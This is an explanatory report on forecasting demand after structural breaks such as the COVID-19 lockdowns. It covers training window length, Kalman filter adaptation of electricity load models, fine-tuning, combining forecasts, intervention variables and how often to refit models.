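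When the relationship was fairly strong and the whole history was consistent, every model usually beat a forecast of zero. In the simulations closest to real markets, the models did so in 80% to 96% of the series. Contradictory older data lowered the share of series in which the models beat zero in all 30 combinations of model, type of simulation and direction of change.

In the same market-like simulations, the accuracy of a simple regression on the latest 65 returns depended heavily on the time since the break. At 16 returns after the break, most of the regression's data still followed the old relationship, and it did worse than a forecast of zero. At 64 returns, all its data followed the new relationship, and it beat the zero forecast in more than 99% of the series.

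Bulut found that longer inputs gave more accurate forecasts of real returns, although the results above might seem to favour short ones. The test covered 56 assets on 434 days from January 2025 to September 2026. Cutting the input from 256 returns to 64 increased the mean absolute error of each of the five models by 1.8 to 4.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 1% to 3%. After large price movements, the increase was 4.1 to 13.6 basis points. Neither input length beat a forecast of zero on average.

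The simulated histories contained a complete reversal at a known date, but the real ones may have contained no change that large. If so, cutting the input mostly removed useful data. The same trade-off between removing outdated data and keeping useful data applies to fitted models.

These effects will probably differ in size for product demand, which usually has a clearer level and seasonal pattern. For daily sales, an input of 64 observations covers about nine weeks, so it includes nothing from the same season a year earlier. For monthly sales, it covers more than five years and in late 2026 would still include all of 2022. A planner can still compare input lengths without retraining, by running a pretrained model again with a shorter input.

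Older data may also be useful because it contains past disruptions. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained forecasting models, general-purpose language models and simple regressions on simulated data for power grids, water networks, road traffic and data centres. Each history contained events in which conditions changed temporarily and the series responded. The models then forecast the response to another event, with its conditions given in advance.

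When the new event repeated an earlier one, the models' errors were 48% to 85% lower than those of a naïve forecast. When it went beyond anything in the history, their errors ranged from 50% lower to 7% higher. Including more past events improved the forecasts, especially for these unfamiliar conditions.

This supports keeping some disrupted periods in the record if the planner can also give the model data on what caused them. A sales history that includes the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, along with the dates when shops had to close, could help a model forecast the effect of another closure. Without those dates, the history would contain only two unexplained drops. Even with them, the planner would need to know when the next closure was coming, and the models in this test were always given that information.

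## Keeping the long history while adapting to recent data

After a partial break, a planner can use the full history to estimate the effects that stayed the same, and add a step variable to let the level change once. An adaptive model goes further by updating a few parameters as new data arrive.

To adapt to recent data while keeping the long history, a forecaster needs some idea of which effects are stable. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) gives an example from electricity grids. When people stop commuting, an operator can expect temperature to affect demand much as before, but the weekly pattern to change a lot. Weekday demand should rise in residential areas and fall in commercial districts.

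### Rescaling a model of French electricity demand

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) starts with a generalized additive model (GAM), which forecasts demand by adding up separate effects of the calendar, the temperature, and demand a day and a week earlier. The effects can be curves, so the model can allow for higher demand on both very cold and very hot days. The paper fits one model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

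They then kept the shape of each effect fixed and multiplied it by a factor that could change over time:

$$\text{demand}_t = \theta_{0,t} + \theta_{1,t}\,f_1(x_{1,t}) + \dots + \theta_{d,t}\,f_d(x_{d,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The effects f come from more than seven years of data, while the factors θ adapt to recent data. If cold weather starts to raise demand by only 80% as much as before, the factor for temperature should fall by a fifth. Each half-hourly model has only ten of these factors, so a few weeks of new data can be enough to adjust them.

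A Kalman filter updates the factors after each new observation. For a single number, such as the average level of sales, the update is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times \text{forecast error}, \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}$$

where P is the variance that describes the uncertainty about the estimate and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a planner has 96 months of sales averaging 100, with a noise standard deviation of 10. P is then about 1 and K about 0.01. If sales drop to 70, the estimate falls only to 99.7.

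A planner who knows that something has changed can add, say, 900 to P before the update. K then rises to 0.90, and the estimate falls to 73. Over the next two months K drops to 0.47 and then 0.32, so the filter soon behaves much like an average of the post-break months.

Obst and colleagues compared two main filter settings. The static filter assumes that the factors never change and weights every past day equally, like an expanding window. The dynamic filter adds a little uncertainty each day, by an amount that suited the pre-lockdown data. They also tried both filters with a large increase in uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. The table gives the MAPE for these and several other methods.

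| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| ARIMA, using past demand only | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Static filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Static filter with a break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Dynamic filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
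| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday forecast | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Weighted combination with the Saturday forecast | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month, the static filter was hardly better than the fixed model, because a few lockdown days had little weight relative to the years of earlier data. The increase in uncertainty cut its error from 4.81% to 2.79%. With that increase, the static and dynamic filters performed almost equally well. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the filter the date of the break, which forecasters knew from the news.

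Adapting to recent demand was not enough alone. The ARIMA model used no weather data, and its error was about three times that of the GAM even before the lockdown. This suggests that the effects in the GAM were worth keeping. It does not show how many years of data they required, because Obst and colleagues fitted them only to the full period from 2012 to 2019. They also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so all these errors are lower than an operator's would have been.

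### Fine-tuning and data from Italy

Fine-tuning changes the effects instead of rescaling them. Obst and colleagues started from the historical coefficients and moved them in 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fitted the lockdown data better. Because they stopped early, the coefficients stayed close to the old ones unless changing them greatly improved the fit.

Only the coefficients on past demand changed noticeably. In normal times, demand jumps from Sunday to Monday and drops from Friday to Saturday. During the lockdown, demand varied less between days, so the model had to predict a smaller jump and drop. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the best filter.

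Both approaches need some post-break data. Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust their French model. They fitted a similar model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019, then fine-tuned it on data from 28 February 2020 onward. They scaled the resulting changes in the coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added them to the French model.

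On 16 and 17 March, this adjustment reduced the root mean squared error to 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was almost twice that of the fixed model. Fine-tuning on French data corrected this.

The weighted combination gave more weight to forecasts that had recently improved it. One of its 12 forecasts treated every day as a Saturday. It was much too low, with a MAPE of 6.09% in the first month, so a planner who kept only the most accurate methods would have dropped it. But including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because most of the other forecasts were too high.

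### The post-COVID forecasting competition

Other teams could test similar ideas in the competition in which Ziel came third, which Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) describe in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*. The teams received about four years of hourly demand and weather data for one city, from March 2017 to early 2021. In each of 30 daily rounds, they forecast every hour of the next day, then received another day of actual demand.

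The benchmark repeated demand from the most recent complete day of the same type. Of the 37 teams that entered the test period, 20 finished, and only nine were significantly more accurate than the benchmark. The top five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's, while the next four improved on it by 10% or less.

All the leading teams whose methods Farrokhabadi and colleagues summarise updated or refitted their models with data from recent days. Three of the top four combined forecasts from several models, weighting them by recent accuracy.

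These results provide little evidence on how long a training window should be. Every team had the same four years of data, and the teams differed in their models, inputs, combinations and use of the history. The test also covered only 30 winter days, about ten months after the break. The winning team was clearly the best, but the test could not reliably separate the teams ranked second to fifth.

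The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2021), used the same approach as the French study. They fitted their models to data up to January 2020, then adapted them with Kalman filters. The table gives the mean absolute error in megawatts for two of their models over the 30 days. Average demand was about 1,100 MW, so an error of 11 MW is about 1%.

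| Adaptation | Linear regression | GAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Static filter | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Static filter with a break in March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 |
| Dynamic filter | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Dynamic filter with a break in March 2020 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Faster dynamic filter | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Filter that estimates its own speed | 11.5 | 12.7 |

The static filter with a break had done very well in the first months of the French lockdown, but here it made the GAM worse than not adapting at all. The filter allows for no further change after the break in March 2020, so in January 2021 it still gave the spring lockdown as much weight as the latest week. That probably explains the poor result, although the same setting helped the linear regression.

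The faster filter did best in this test, but de Vilmarest and Goude report that it did not do best on earlier data. Combining all the adaptive and unadapted models gave an error of 10.9 MW, slightly below the best single model's. A random forest refitted daily on all available data had an error of 15.0 MW.

### How fast the model should forget

The right speed of adaptation can change within a series. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) also studied French electricity demand, but with daily data. They fitted seven models to data from 2012 to 2018 and left them unchanged until the test ended in January 2021.

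A weighted average of those models' forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest. If they forecast between 90 and 100 and demand falls to 80, no weighted average can match it. Wang and colleagues therefore regressed actual demand on the seven forecasts and a constant, which could adjust for a general drop. They ran the regression with 16 decay rates, which set how quickly older data lose weight. A decay rate of γ gives a nominal memory of 1/(1−γ) days, so 0.95 gives 20 days and 0.99 gives 100.

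Before the lockdown, the best memory was about 1,000 days. During the lockdown it was about 44 days, and afterwards about 3,300, which is roughly the length of the whole record. These memories apply to the corrections, not to the training data of the seven models, but the trade-off is the same as for a window. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the total error in which, ignoring constants and smaller terms, the best memory is

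$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{dT}{P_T}}$$

where d is the number of coefficients in the correction, T is the number of forecasts and P_T is the total distance that the ideal coefficients move over the period. If they move four times as far, the best memory halves. A forecaster does not know P_T in advance, so Wang and colleagues combined all 16 corrections and the seven original forecasts, again with weights based on past accuracy. The table gives the root mean squared errors in megawatts.

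| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of the seven fixed models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single memory, chosen afterwards | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Combination of fixed models and corrections | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

Correcting the forecasts mattered far more than finding the best memory length. A single memory of about 700 days achieved nine-tenths of the total improvement, but Wang and colleagues could identify it only after the test. The full combination did slightly better without that hindsight, and it also beat three kinds of Kalman filter that estimate how fast to adapt.

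Such large gains depend on the models making different mistakes. On two other data sets, where the original models' errors were very similar, the method reduced the error by less than 0.5%.

*Learning from Yesterday's Error* (2026) proposes a similar approach for traffic demand. It argues that new infrastructure or a policy change often shifts demand by a persistent amount without changing the underlying patterns. A forecaster can then use recent errors to correct the forecasts and leave the model as it is. If forecasts have been about 30 trips too high every morning this week, the simplest correction is to subtract 30 from tomorrow morning's forecast. This would not be enough if the morning peak had moved to a different hour.

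### Adding information about the cause

Data on restrictions or people's movements can show that demand is changing before many new observations are available. Wang and colleagues also tested TabICL, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it all the available history each day, but its error during lockdown was still 2,944 MW. Adding an index of government restrictions reduced the error to 1,133 MW.

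Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine on New York City's electricity demand from 21 March to 30 June 2020. The models' MAPEs were between 8.2% and 10.8%. Fine-tuning the models with new observations changed these errors by at most 0.1 percentage points, while adding a correction based on mobile phone data on people's movements lowered them by 2 to 4 points.

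The forecasts started only two weeks after the state of emergency, so there was little new data for fine-tuning. Some of the benefit may also have come from fitting a correction to lockdown errors, regardless of the data used, since corrections based on electricity prices also reduced the error for all three models, though usually by less.

Results for New York's statewide grid were less encouraging. In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, the three neural networks had errors of 4.8% to 5.3% with movement data and 4.0% to 4.3% with weather data. Using COVID-19 case counts raised the errors to between 5.4% and 8.1%. Case counts were less directly related to electricity use than movement or weather.

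### Strategies for an interruption

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar compare six ways to handle a disrupted period. The choice depends largely on whether the planner needs forecasts for the disruption or only for the time after it.

| Strategy | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use a highly adaptive model | Recent demand is the best guide | It forgets the old seasonal pattern and may follow noise |
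| Add intervention variables | A few variables can describe the disruption, and the rest of the pattern is unchanged | With little data, the estimated effects can be badly wrong |
| Set the period to missing | Demand will return to its earlier pattern | Forecasts are wrong during the disruption, and afterwards if demand has changed |
| Replace the period with estimates | As above, and the estimates are realistic | The model treats the estimates as real data and understates the uncertainty |
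| Give the period less weight | Disrupted data contain some useful information | Most forecasting software does not accept weights |
| Average several methods | Their errors will partly cancel | Some methods forecast what will happen and others what would have happened without the disruption |

They tried most of these strategies on monthly visitor arrivals to Australia, forecasting the following year at the end of 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. No strategy could predict the border closure from data up to 2019. For 2021, an adaptive exponential smoothing model correctly forecast that arrivals would stay very low. Its forecast for 2022 was too flat because the data included only a small rise in late 2021, but by the end of 2022 the model had adapted to the recovery.

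The intervention model had one variable for the closure and another for a steady recovery from October 2021. It also did well for 2021, but its forecasts for 2022 were far too high because it estimated the speed of the recovery from only three months of data. It also assumed that the disruption would end after October 2022, which nobody knew in December 2021.

When Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar set March 2020 to October 2022 to missing, the forecasts for 2021 and 2022 showed what might have happened without the pandemic, so an airline could not have used them to plan flights in those years. The forecast for 2023 was much better, but it relied on only two months of post-disruption data and its range was too narrow.

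Replacing the missing months with averages from the three years before the pandemic gave similar forecasts with even narrower ranges. Averaging the different methods gave poor forecasts for 2021 and 2022, when some methods predicted closed borders and others predicted a normal year.

Pedestrian traffic in Melbourne was better suited to intervention variables because the city had six lockdowns in two years. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar forecast average daily counts from 25 sensors one week ahead throughout 2020 and 2021. An ARIMA model with no information about lockdowns forecast poorly for the first few weeks of the first lockdown, but only for a day or two at the start of each later one.

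Adding a variable for lockdown days improved the forecasts slightly overall. It didn't help around the first lockdown, when many people stayed at home before the official start and were slow to return afterwards. For later lockdowns, the model could estimate the effect from earlier ones. However, it used lockdown dates that a forecaster would not always have known a week ahead.

Averaging the two models worked fairly well because both were forecasting actual traffic. Replacing the lockdown days with estimates produced lines that ran smoothly across the lockdowns, but these estimates used data from after each lockdown, so they were not real forecasts.

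Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar do not rank the strategies by a single error measure because some are not meant to forecast the disruption. They recommend intervention variables if the disruption is simple to describe, and an adaptive model if it is complex, its timing is unknown, or demand is unlikely to return to its old pattern. Setting the disrupted period to missing suits a planner who needs forecasts only for the time after it. They consider weights a promising compromise, but had not used them in practice and did not test them.

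### The risk of chasing noise

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar warn that adaptive models take time to respond to a disruption and can then adapt to noise. They add that people often prefer a model that adapts quickly, without recognising that it is not necessarily more accurate.

Exponential smoothing shows the trade-off. Suppose demand shifts by one standard deviation of the noise. Three months later, a faster model with a γ of 0.7 has an MSFE of 1.29 times the noise variance, compared with 1.58 for a slower model with a γ of 0.9. From the tenth month on, the slower model is more accurate, and in the long run its MSFE is 1.05 times the noise variance, compared with 1.18 for the faster one. A one-month rush that lifts sales by 30 units raises the faster model's next forecast by 9 units and the slower model's by 3.

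The winning competition team, de Vilmarest and Goude, made a similar mistake by hand. They kept changing their procedure during the 30 days, and on one day they relied entirely on the model that had done best in the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their original procedure.

Unusual new data can also make an updated model worse. The statewide New York study added the latest week of demand to the training data each week. This made little difference in most weeks, but in the seventh week of the stay-at-home order the errors rose sharply, which the researchers attribute to the data from the week before. Over the full ten weeks, the updated networks were no more accurate on average than those trained only on pre-lockdown weekends.

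*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) gives general reasons for such failures. Extreme events provide few informative observations, actual demand figures may arrive late, and rapid updates can be unstable.

A method that adapts well in ordinary times can fail after a break. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained models of influenza-like illness, which affects demand for clinics, on data from 2009 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to 2026. In one comparison, the adaptation method SOLID had a mean absolute error of 1.26 on pre-pandemic data and 4.06 on the later data. Another method, OneNet, had a higher error than SOLID on the pre-pandemic data, at 1.60, but a much lower one on the later data, at 2.46.

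### How often to refit

Frequent refitting may be unnecessary when demand is stable. Zanotti compared retraining schedules, ranging from every week to only once a year, on two sets of retail sales with stable demand. One covered daily sales of 28,298 product and store combinations at Walmart, and the other weekly sales of 15,053 products, mostly sold online.

Less frequent refitting did not harm the point forecasts, which give a single figure for expected sales. For the Walmart data, the differences between schedules were not statistically significant. For the online data, refitting less often than weekly improved accuracy. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%.

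Forecasts of the range of possible sales were more sensitive to how often the model was refitted. On the Walmart data, they became up to 5% or 6% less accurate as refitting became rarer. A shop that uses these ranges to set safety stock may therefore want to refit more often than one that needs only a central forecast. Zanotti suggests about once a month as a reasonable balance.

The models could still respond to some changes between refits because their inputs included recent sales, but that may not be enough after a break. As a compromise, Zanotti suggests refitting only when forecast errors pass a threshold, but did not test this.

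Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, tested this kind of rule on demand for computing power in Alibaba's data centres. Their neural network updates only when a measure of change passes a threshold set on earlier data. It used 20% of the computation that constant updating required, and achieved 54% of the improvement from constant updating on one set of records and 96% on a more volatile set.

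Three standard methods for detecting change never triggered an update, while the new method triggered 42 in 301 steps. A company that plans to refit its model only after a warning should therefore check that its method would have detected past breaks.
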